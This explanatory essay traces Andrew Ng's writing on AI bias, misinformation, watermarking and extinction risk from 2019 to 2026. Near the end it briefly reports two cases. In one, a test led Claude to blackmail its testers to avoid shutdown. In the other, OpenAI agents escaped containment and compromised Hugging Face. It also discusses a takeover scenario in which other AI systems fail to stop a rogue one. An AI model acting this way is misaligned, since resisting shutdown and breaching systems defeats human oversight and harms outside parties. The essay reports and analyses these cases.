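# Andrew Ng on bias, misinformation and deepfakes as the real harms of AI

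## Ng's newsletter and his early letters on bias, 2019 to 2022

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, has written a weekly letter to AI developers since 2019. In it he dismisses the idea that AI could kill off humanity, but he treats biased decisions, misinformation, election manipulation and deepfakes as real harms that need remedies.

Ng was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, served as chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and co-founded Coursera, which offers online courses. According to the speaker biography for his keynote *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021), he had also founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI skills, and Landing AI, which he ran. He was also managing general partner of the investment firm AI Fund and an adjunct professor at Stanford. Ng's own firms sell or finance some of the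 remedies he recommends for bias.

DeepLearning.AI publishes the newsletter, The Batch. Each issue opens with a letter that begins "Dear friends" and is signed "Andrew". Unsigned news reports by the staff follow, and most end with a line of opinion labeled "We're thinking". Only the letters are Ng's own words, though readers can easily mistake that "we" for him.

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system produces systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. *Daemon Spawn, AGI Takeover, Deepfake Deluge, Bias Crisis*, the 2019 Halloween issue of The Batch, gave the example of a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after an in-house audit found that it rated men much higher than women. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it is called disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered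 with AI, that shows something that did not happen. Plenty of misinformation involves no deepfake. For example, the makers of a viral 2019 video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem to slur her words just by changing the playback speed.

Ng joked about rogue AI in his Halloween letter, writing that if your AI project fails, it is probably not because the neural network became sentient and tried to enslave humanity. The staff's article on the same fear was more serious in tone, and called the emergence of general intelligence from the systems of the time "pure speculation".

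Ng's serious letters of that autumn dealt with what engineers should do about ordinary misuse. In *How Should We Manage AI threats?*, from October 2019, he reacted to a paper on generating fake reader comments for news articles. Some years earlier, an acquaintance had told him about building a similar tool. Ng privately consulted a few colleagues, but none of them knew what to do, and he kept quiet. He still did not know whether keeping quiet was right. Secrecy had slowed the spread of nuclear and biological weapons, but publicizing a threat lets people prepare defences. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can report it to the vendor and allow time for a patch, but Ng saw no clear equivalent for AI.

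He returned to the problem in *AI Ethics Must Be Actionable*. The letter dates from about 11 December 2019, judging by its issue of The Batch, *Amazon's Surveillance Network, AI That Gets the Facts Right, Deepfakes Get Regulated*, which reports that New Zealand's White Island volcano erupted that Monday. Ng cited a survey of 84 AI ethics statements and singled out one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which says that AI should benefit people and the planet. When he asked engineers what effect such statements had on their daily work, they answered "pretty much none". He wanted the AI community to write its own code, and his company had just held meetups in Hong Kong, Manila, Singapore and Tokyo, where attendees in each city drafted three rules, preferably beginning "An AI engineer should …". Ng did not say who would check that engineers followed the rules.

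### PULSE and the quarrel over its cause

In June 2020 the field got a concrete case to argue about in *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), research software designed to turn blurry photographs of faces into sharp ones. The task has no single right answer, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred image. Earlier systems were trained to minimise the average error per pixel, which pushed them towards a blurry average of the possible faces. PULSE picks one sharp face instead.

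It does so by searching. StyleGAN, an image generator that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had already trained on photographs from Flickr, turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. PULSE starts from a random list, has StyleGAN draw the face, shrinks that face to the size of the blurred input and measures how far the two differ. It then adjusts the numbers to narrow the difference and tries again, for 100 rounds, which takes about five seconds. Write G for the generator, z for the list of numbers, DS for the shrinking step and B for the blurred input. PULSE is then looking for a z such that

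‖DS(G(z)) − B‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. With an input of 16 by 16 pixels, any face that shrinks to roughly the right 256 pixels will pass. The condition contains nothing about who was in the photograph.

On 20 June a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. Menon and colleagues added a discussion of bias to their paper and tested several explanations. Searching different regions of StyleGAN's space and trying many more random starting points made no apparent difference. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, which produces white faces far more often than others. They cited an earlier analysis of its output that classed 72.6 percent of the faces as white and 10.1 percent as Black. Their original tests had not revealed the problem because they used a standard set of celebrity photographs, almost 90 percent of them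 of white people.

The unsigned report in The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* mistakenly said that the researchers trained their system on a more diverse dataset and that its accuracy "with respect to race" then ranged from 79 to 90 percent. This gave the impression that more diverse data had largely cured the problem. PULSE has no training stage of its own, and Menon and colleagues did not retrain StyleGAN. They used FairFace, a collection of photographs with a better balance of races, as a test, with five runs on each of 100 photographs per group. The percentages measure how often the search found any face that matched the input when shrunk, so a run that turned a Black man into a white man would count as a success. The rate was 79.2 percent for photographs of Black people, 83.4 for white people and 90.2 for Latino or Hispanic people.

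The public argument centred on an experiment that remained hypothetical. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", in one of the tweets The Gradient collected. He added that if the same system were trained on photographs from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." LeCun protested that he had meant only this case. He then listed five sources of social bias in machine learning: the data, the choice of features, the model's architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing excused designers from responsibility for assumptions they had never examined. The argument grew heated, and LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter.

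LeCun was probably right about why Obama came out white, given what Menon and colleagues had ruled out. But his Senegal example supports his argument less than he supposed. A system that makes everyone look African has the same defect with different victims. That defect comes partly from an objective that accepts any face with matching pixels. People also chose the celebrity benchmark that hid the problem. The objective and the benchmark were both design decisions, which is closer to Gebru's side of the argument.

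### The payday-loan argument

Ng's letter in that issue, *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, appeared on 1 July 2020. He mentioned the exchange without saying who had won, and used a different example.

In a hypothetical example from Ng, developers find perfectly unbiased data and build a system that helps lenders set interest rates for payday loans, which are small, quick loans that often carry very high interest. Neither the data nor the model discriminates against any group. Ng noted that a lender in California could charge 459 percent interest on a $100 loan for 14 days, and that the Black community in the United States uses payday loans disproportionately. He concluded that even a fair algorithm would hurt that community especially. Bias can therefore enter through the choice of what to build and where to deploy it, even when the data is unbiased.

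The 459 percent is a yearly rate. For 14 days the charge on $100 is 100 × 4.59 × 14/365, or about $17.60. Someone who took out such loans back to back for a year would pay about $459 in charges and still owe the original $100.

The table uses two hypothetical groups of 10,000 adults to show how equal prices produce unequal losses. The take-up rates and number of loans are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
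|---|---|---|
| Share who borrow | 12% | 4% |
| Borrowers | 1,200 | 400 |
| Loans per borrower in a year | 5 | 5 |
| Charge per loan | $17.60 | $17.60 |
| Total charges | $105,600 | $35,200 |
| Charges per adult in the group | $10.56 | $3.52 |

An auditor who compared prices would find no gap, yet group A pays three times as much. If the lender's software raises every charge by 10 percent, it still treats all borrowers alike, but the difference between the groups grows from $7.04 to about $7.74 per adult.

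Ng's argument also depends on his assumption that the loans leave borrowers worse off. The table shows who pays, but not whether they get enough in return. If a $17.60 charge saves someone from a larger penalty on an unpaid bill, heavy use by one group could mean that the group benefits more. Payday lenders were also charging these rates without AI, so the developers are responsible for the extra loans or higher prices that their system causes, but hardly for the whole trade. Neither point weakens Ng's more general claim, because a test of the model will not reveal whether payday loans help or harm borrowers.

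The Batch's staff later read the letter as siding with Gebru. *Representing the Underrepresented*, an unsigned report, credits her with the view that bias arises from wider social disparities and adds "we agree, as we said in a weekly letter". That is a fair reading of the payday-loan example, though Ng had been more guarded.

### Remedies and their reach

In the July letter, Ng proposed education as the remedy. He wrote that developers have a greater responsibility than ever to learn about the social context of their technology as well as the technology itself. Over the following year he added more technical proposals, illustrating each with an example from lending.

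In his letter of 5 August 2020, *Making AI Fair, Accountable, and Reliable*, Ng described regional banks that buy credit-scoring systems from AI vendors without the expertise to evaluate them, and may unintentionally charge minority groups higher interest. He wanted independent parties to examine such systems by an established procedure. He also wanted auditors and vendors to settle the criteria together in advance, including which groups to protect, to avoid "gotcha" situations. Agreed criteria make an audit more predictable, but they also give the vendor a say in what the auditor looks for. Ng cited Credo AI, which builds auditing tools, as an example of useful work, and disclosed that AI Fund had invested in it.

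In February 2021, Ng warned in *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* that a high average score can hide bad results on a "slice", or subset, of the data. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model predicts repayment correctly for 95 percent of a majority that makes up nine-tenths of applicants, but for only 70 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 92.5 percent. Ng advised developers to measure performance separately for each important group, and he called it "foolhardy" to blindly deploy a lending model that was disproportionately inaccurate for a minority.

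Ng's letter of 18 August 2021, in The Batch's *Apple Weakens Privacy, AI's Invention Wins A Patent*, discussed what to do when a model performs poorly on one slice of the data. He recommended repairing the data for that slice alone, because changing the algorithm tends to change its behaviour everywhere. Developers can check whether labellers are consistent and give them clearer instructions if not. They can also collect or synthesise more examples of the kind the model gets wrong. Ng argued that large neural networks have enough capacity to learn from the additions without getting worse at everything else.

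Ng called this approach "data-centric" AI. Fortune (2022) described him as an evangelist for it in an article that also covered Landing AI and its manufacturing customers, including Foxconn and Denso. The method suits images from a factory camera better than loan applications. Ng's claim about harmless additions covered only "unstructured" data such as images, speech and text, and a loan application is mostly a table of figures. Labels are also harder to repair in lending, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The techniques in Ng's letter do not fully answer its opening question of how to fix a biased lending model when group membership is not among its inputs.

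Subset checks also have limits. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that a difference in performance between groups need not mean that the model is unfair. For example, one group's repayments may be harder to predict because its incomes are less regular. Forcing performance to be equal can then do harm without making the model fairer. A gap is a reason to investigate, which is roughly how Ng used it, but there may be nothing to correct.

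None of the technical remedies solves the problem of the payday lender. The model is assumed to be equally accurate for every group, so it passes the subset check and the data needs no repair. It would also pass an audit like that of August 2020, unless the criteria included the product's effects. Education can help, because a developer who knows who takes out these loans can decline to build the system, but this works only if the developer is free to refuse and no one else accepts the job. A legal limit on charges would not depend on anyone's conscience, but Ng did not propose one in these letters. He called for fair underwriting rules later.

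### Two letters on institutions

Gebru left Google in December 2020, in a dispute over a research paper about the dangers of a new branch of AI. Outlook India reported that she said Google had fired her, that Google told its staff she had resigned, and that more than 1,200 employees signed a letter alleging "unprecedented research censorship". Ng responded on 9 December in *Values for the AI Community, Part 3*. He called Gebru "a tireless champion of diversity and fairness in AI" and praised her work on bias in face recognition. He also praised Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI and a friend of his. He had spoken to neither of them and declined to judge the dispute.

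Instead, he drew much the same general lesson as he had a year before. He argued that AI had no shared values or norms like those that lead every doctor to put the patient first, and that without them the community could not hold individuals and companies to account. The comparison leaves out licensing boards, which can stop a doctor from practising. Shared values would also do little to help a researcher whose employer objects to her paper, since Gebru and Google could both have endorsed fairness and transparency and still have parted.

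A month later, in the week after the attack on the US Capitol, Ng wrote *How AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2021). He observed that recommendation engines can drive polarisation and asked how developers might build ones that bring people together. He also criticised technology platforms for what looked like improvised decisions to ban people, including President Trump, and asked for consistent rules that AI could help apply.

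### Bias in hiring and lending since

Recent tests of language models give mixed results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) put fourteen models in the role of a recruiter, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. In contrast to the older pro-white bias, every model from 2024 onward showed either no significant racial gap or a preference for Black applicants of between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points. The results were worse in lending, where *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four small open models real mortgage applications in versions that were financially identical but placed the home in a mostly white or a minority neighbourhood. Three of the four models rejected the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points, and instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. The neighbourhood stands in for race in this test, which is the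 difficulty Ng raised in 2021 about groups that are not an explicit input.

Both of those studies were experiments. The best evidence on software that employers actually used comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which draws on records of 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers in 11 sectors. One vendor's algorithms had assessed every application. General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, identifies the platform as pymetrics. The researchers looked for adverse impact, the term in US employment law for a selection procedure that passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another. They found that 25.87 percent of applications from Black applicants, and 14.74 percent of those from Asian applicants, went to positions with adverse impact against the applicant's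 own group. These percentages measure how many applications went through a skewed screening, not how many were rejected. General reports that about 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if the algorithms had passed them at the rate of the most successful group for each position.

Earlier studies had pooled all of the vendor's data and found little wrong, but pooling can hide disparities. If two jobs each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the first advances 30 Black and 50 white candidates while the second advances 50 Black and 30 white candidates, the combined total is 80 from each group and shows no disparity. Bommasani and colleagues found disparities by examining each position separately, which applies Ng's advice about slices to jobs as well as to people.

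They also found that applicants were rejected by every employer they tried more often than they would have been if the decisions had been independent, a pattern that checking one employer's results would miss. The researchers attribute this to so many employers relying on the same vendor. Ng asked for independent audits in 2020. Bommasani and colleagues say they are the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale, and suggest that government intervention may be needed to open up the data.

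## Present harms against extinction risk, from 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning.

Ng replied the following week in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in The Batch. He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The risks he recognised were bias, unfairness, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power. He also quoted a list of real harms from the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry: "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft, labor exploitation".

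The lists overlap on unfair treatment and, more loosely, on bad information. Bender called doomsaying a huge distraction from such harms, and Ng agreed. But he also held that AI's net impact was "a massive contribution to society", through better healthcare, safer cars and cheaper goods. He saw the harms as defects in something worth having. Bender does not share that view of the industry. Two items on her list, data theft and labour exploitation, concern how companies build AI, so a fairer or more accurate product would not fix either.

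Ng said he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously and report what he learned. He reported back that October in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, and expanded his argument in December in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He argued that extinction scenarios are too vague to test, that fear of them deters students and uses up lawmakers' limited attention, and that some people who spread the fear benefit from it.

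### Vague scenarios, worried students and who gains

The people Ng consulted worried that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI system might inadvertently wipe out humanity, as humans have wiped out other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". They amounted to "it could happen", which he could not disprove, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and kill us.

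This is a reasonable complaint about the second scenario, which includes no sequence of events. It is weaker against the first, because Ng told the Senate how to watch for it. Before a poorly funded terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous organism, he argued, pharmaceutical companies would be producing numerous cures quickly and cheaply. Anyone can check whether that is happening, though the warning might come late, since cures, unlike weapons, have to be safe. The comparison with aliens also leaves out that companies are spending billions of dollars to make AI more capable.

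Ng's evidence about students was thin. He said that high-school students on courses designed by Kira Learning, which he disclosed was in the portfolio of his own AI Fund, were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might end humanity and they didn't want to be part of that. He did not say how many had told the company this, or whether any of them had changed their plans. Ng described each student who stays away as a loss, but if the danger is real, some of them are making a sensible choice. Even a good count would therefore support his argument only for readers who already agree with him about the risk.

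In his October letter, Ng wrote that these fears benefit individuals who win attention and speaking fees, nonprofits that raise money to fight "the phantoms that they've conjured", and legislators who attract campaign contributions by acting tough on tech companies. He added that lobbyists for large companies, some of which would prefer not to compete with free open-source software, wanted governments to require licences for large AI models. When he made the argument to the Senate, he put large companies first and left out legislators. Both times he said that some of the people spreading these fears were sincere.

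The same reasoning applies to Ng. His fund invests in AI companies, which tend to do better with fewer rules and with free models to build on, and DeepLearning.AI teaches the students he is afraid of losing. He benefits from public calm about AI about as plainly as a safety charity that needs donations benefits from alarm. Having an interest doesn't make either of them wrong, but it is a reason to look harder at their evidence, which on extinction is mostly a matter of judgement on both sides.

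### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

In June 2023, Ng wrote that no nuclear power had publicly considered letting AI launch nuclear weapons on its own, and that time regulators spend preventing this is time they don't spend on data privacy, transparency or antitrust. He told the Senate that Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" and that worries about catastrophe might distract them from AI products that were actually risky.

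Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

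The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if fear of extinction crowded out other worries. The 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three studies.

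One result did favor Ng's view. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In the third and largest study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The drop in the second study was probably noise, but only two of the three studies measured this.

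The experiments are good evidence that extinction stories do not make ordinary people care less about bias. They are much weaker evidence about Congress, because a survey respondent can give both kinds of risk the highest rating, but a committee cannot spend the same hours on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

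The argument that extinction talk distracts institutions from present harms depends on a chain of causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses whether each supposed effect of that talk has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would even draw attention away from present harms. One supposed effect is more hype and investment, but the paper gives a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money and worry about extinction followed. To make his case this way, Ng would need to point to a measure on privacy or bias that stalled because lawmakers were busy with extinction, and he named none.

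Lawmakers have dealt with both kinds of risk in at least one case. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act covers disinformation, major accidents and loss of human control over AI. Enforcement takes more work than writing a paragraph, though, and the staff who do it may well have to choose between risks. Ng's own advice to the Senate would also have taken some government time, since he wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write out realistic AI risk scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and quantify the chance of each. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to critics who want to talk only about present risks, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds. How much care extinction deserves depends largely on how likely it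 is, and Ng gave the Senate a figure for that.

### One in ten million

Ng reached his estimate of the risk with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that splits a question into steps and multiplies together a guess for each. He considered an AI takeover that kills everyone within 100 years. First, one of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng's example was a system that is asked to cut carbon emissions and decides to do it by eliminating people. Next, the other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it. Finally, it gains the means to kill every human, perhaps through nuclear weapons. The table compares his guesses with an invented, more pessimistic set.

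| Step | Ng's guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| A top AI system goes rogue | 0.1% | 10% |
| Other leading systems fail to stop it | 1% | 20% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1% | 10% |
| All three happen within a century | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| Average deaths per century, among 8 billion people | 800 | 16 million |

Ng pointed out that if the chance is 1 in 10 million per century, we should expect to wait about a billion years for this catastrophe. If he is right, his priorities make sense, because senators have little reason to spend time on a danger that would kill an average of eight people a year worldwide. At 1 in 500, the same arithmetic makes it one of the world's most serious problems. The higher guesses are not obviously less reasonable than his, and nobody has measured any of the six probabilities.

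Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gives an even higher estimate. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. That is at least a million times Ng's figure, for a period one-tenth as long. Ng had already told the Senate, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people overestimate the chance of very unlikely events, so averaging experts' opinions is a poor guide. But this argument assumes that extinction is very unlikely, which is the point in dispute, and the three inputs to Ng's own estimate are also opinions.

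The calculation also covers only one route to extinction. If the risk from each route is small, the total is roughly their sum. Ng discussed AI-enabled bioweapons separately in his statement, without estimating their risk. He assumed that the rogue system would be one of the best in the world, which he acknowledged was debatable. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes less direct routes, in which the social and political harms of existing AI make other existential dangers worse. If that is right, some of the harms on Ng's list add to the total risk.

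Then there is the multiplication. For three events the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

so the second and third guesses have to describe a world in which a leading AI system has already gone wrong. The same cause might well defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) there is a 1 percent chance that the training methods shared by all the leading companies have a hidden flaw. If they have, a system goes rogue with a probability of 10 percent, the other systems would miss it with a probability of 50 percent, and it could get the means to kill everyone with a probability of 10 percent. If they haven't, no system goes rogue, and the other two probabilities are about 0.5 and 0.9 percent. Averaged over both cases, the three steps have the very probabilities that Ng gave them. Yet the chance of all three together is 1% × 10% ×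 50% × 10%, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times his answer.

Ng said that the calculation was hypothetical and meant to illustrate a method, and that more rigorous study would give a better figure. That is a fair defence of the method, which at least makes people say which step they disagree with. But it doesn't support his next remark, that he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless, because the small result comes entirely from the small guesses.

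Ng's reason for the first and smallest guess was that advanced AI systems already know that people want them, by default, to obey the law and do no harm. In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he discussed a later experiment that bears on this, in which Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with being shut down. He objected that skilled researchers had worked hard to push the system into a corner, and that news reports had made the behaviour seem natural. He was right that such a test can't measure how often models scheme. But his first step requires only one top system to go badly wrong once in a hundred years, and over that time a great many systems will be cornered without anyone planning it.

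In 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI agents from OpenAI escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and OpenAI paused part of its work on frontier models. Sharp (2026), who thinks the alarm that followed was absurd, likewise describes in *Some of All Fears* agents that broke containment during testing. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, so the incident does not give a better number for the first step. But it weakens Ng's reason for making that number so small, because whatever the agents knew about the law did not keep them out of another company's systems.

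### Campaigners and hackers in 2026

By 2026 Ng thought the argument about extinction was largely won and had begun to worry about what his opponents would say next. His *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, written in late March, described a large study in which a British group tested messages meant to raise alarm about AI. Messages about extinction mostly failed to move people. Those about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children motivated people to act. Ng said he respected anyone with a sincere concern, including about extinction, but objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI.

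*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the kind of research Ng had in mind. It tested messages on 1,063 people and recommends that campaigners talk about harms close to home, such as disrupted employment and damage to mental health, because warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. This counts against the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since if most people are unmoved by the prospect of extinction, it can hardly be displacing their other worries.

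In 2023 Ng wanted less talk of extinction and more about harms such as bias and job losses. Three years later campaigners were talking about present harms, and he suspected their motives. The two positions are compatible, since a person can pick a real problem for a cynical reason. Ng also said that warfare, jobs, children and the environment all deserved serious attention. But he proposed to judge an argument partly by whether its proponents were consistent or just promoting whatever would sway the public. A message test measures only how persuasive a claim is, so a campaigner who privately cares most about extinction may still be right about what chatbots do to teenagers.

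His arguments were stronger where he disputed particular claims. He argued that data centres are very efficient for the work they do, and that some businesses that had overhired during the pandemic were blaming AI for their layoffs. In this letter he still called job displacement, one of the five risks on his 2023 list, "a real problem", but he thought people exaggerated it. As a warning, he said that oil companies had stoked fear of nuclear power and that this had led to millions of early deaths from dirtier fuels. In the same letter, he backed a White House plan for federal law to override state limits on AI development.

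On hacking, by contrast, Ng became more concerned. In 2023 he told the Senate that if AI made software flaws easier to find, defenders would have the advantage because they could patch them. He saw one realistic danger, a mismatch in which, for example, a hostile state uses advanced AI against a regional bank that has nothing comparable. In June 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos proved much better at finding such flaws, he wrote about the subject again in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*. He still expected defenders to win in the long run, but he called it "a legitimate risk" that, until then, attackers could exploit weaknesses that defenders had lacked the resources to find and fix.

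Ng's Senate statement had listed three hypothesised catastrophes: an AI takeover, AI-enabled hacking and AI-enabled bioweapons. Within three years, a new model led him to take the hacking risk seriously enough to support government action. He backed a White House executive order for companies that build frontier models. The order called for stronger cyber defences and set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government. Ng called it "a close call" but a reasonable compromise. In the same letter, he still described extinction as science fiction.

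He then warned against overreaction, using hair braiding as an example. Many American states require hundreds of hours of training before someone may braid hair for money. Ng thought having no rules would be better, since the worst a braider is likely to do is spread lice or an infection. The example is less helpful for hacking, where the possible losses are far larger, and Ng had just endorsed a government response.

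### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed a request for the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

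Ng, who had worked with both Amodei and Altman earlier in their careers, responded on Bloomberg TV. Constantin reports that he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had done before. This repeats the incentive argument of 2023, which fits some of the people giving these warnings better than others. A leading company may well profit from rules that burden its rivals, but it is harder to see what Coxon gained, beyond attention, by giving up a job at one of the most valuable AI companies. Coxon's post drew 150 million views and prompted a series of resignation posts in the same style, many of them jokes. Constantin writes that The Next Web found imitation but no sign of coordination.

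*Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, summarises an interview that Ng gave to The Economist's podcast *Inside Tech* on 13 October. He said that AI posed no significant existential risk and that efforts to prevent one were unnecessary. He argued that alarm was distracting politicians from concrete problems such as fake intimate images made without a person's consent, which deserved strict laws. He regarded the attack on Hugging Face as an engineering problem to be solved. In his view, AI becomes safer with every fault that developers find, much as commercial aviation did.

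The comparison with aviation works for small failures that come first and get noticed, as the Hugging Face incident did. It is less reassuring about a failure that leaves nobody to investigate. Aviation also became safe under public agencies that approve each airliner design before it carries passengers, whereas Ng has opposed licences for large AI models since 2023. He could reply that an airliner is a product with a particular use and a general-purpose model is closer to an engine, but those agencies certify engines too.

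## Misinformation and elections, from July 2023

Ng opposed licences for large AI models, but in July 2023 he welcomed a pledge by seven companies to develop ways, such as watermarks, for users to know when content is AI-generated. The pledge was one of the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had just agreed with the White House. In *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, Ng wrote that most of the commitments were vague enough for everyone to declare success without doing much new. He thought the watermarking pledge was concrete enough to test whether the government's soft approach to regulation worked.

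### Watermarks and the seven companies

A watermark is a signal that a developer places in AI-generated content so that others can identify it later. The simplest kind for images alters the last binary digit of some pixels. A computer stores a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference between 182 and 183. The generator sets the last digits of chosen pixels to a fixed pattern, and a detector checks for that pattern. Compressing the picture can scramble those digits. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes more robust methods that need more computing power. One hides the signal in the mix of coarse and fine detail that image compression works on. Another works with diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually cleaning up random noise. The developer plants a pattern in the starting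 noise, and a matching detector can recover traces of it from the finished picture.

In text, the signal has to lie in the choice of words. One common method uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half afresh at each word, and the model leans slightly towards the half labelled "green". Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If a text has n words and g of them are green, the detector calculates

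z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4),

which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the count and the half that chance would produce. With 140 green words out of 200, z is about 5.7, and ordinary writing would score that high less than once in ten million texts. Rewording the text lowers the score, and a very short text can't give a reliable one.

Ng thought watermarking was feasible and good for society, but he also thought many companies wouldn't want it. A business that uses a language model to write marketing copy may not want readers to know, and search engines might rank the copy lower. A model maker that watermarks its output therefore risks losing customers to rivals that don't. A joint pledge by the largest companies reduces that risk, though customers can still go to a company that hasn't signed.

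They can also use open-source systems. Ng conceded that watermarking would be very difficult to enforce on these, because users can modify the software to turn it off. Open-weights models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or alter, have the same problem. If separate code adds the watermark after the model has made a picture, the user can delete that code. Meta has worked with outside researchers on building the watermark into the generation process, which would make it harder to remove.

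Ng singled out this commitment because it was measurable. He suggested looking back after three to six months and sorting the seven companies by whether they had a robust system, a weak one that users could avoid (by paying for unmarked output, say) or none. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues came later and covers only images, but it allows a partial answer. Google puts an invisible watermark in the pixels of images from its Imagen models and offers a related detection tool, so it comes closest to Ng's top group. Meta says it uses an invisible watermark along with visible marks and metadata (descriptive text attached to the image file), but it does not share the detector, so outsiders can't judge how robust the watermark is.

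Of the 50 widely used image generators in the audit, only 38 percent had adequate watermarking and only 8 percent adequately labelled deepfakes. The seven signatories make only some of those systems, so the low figures are better evidence of how little a pledge among large companies binds other developers than of whether the seven kept theirs.

Even a well-marked image can lose its label before it reaches viewers, because social media platforms often strip metadata from uploaded files. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reviews earlier audits and concludes that platforms had labelled at best about half of AI-generated posts, and that those labels came largely from creators' own disclosures. Chatbots are not much help in identifying such material either. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes tests that he and colleagues at the Brennan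 Center for Justice ran on popular chatbots, most of which could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

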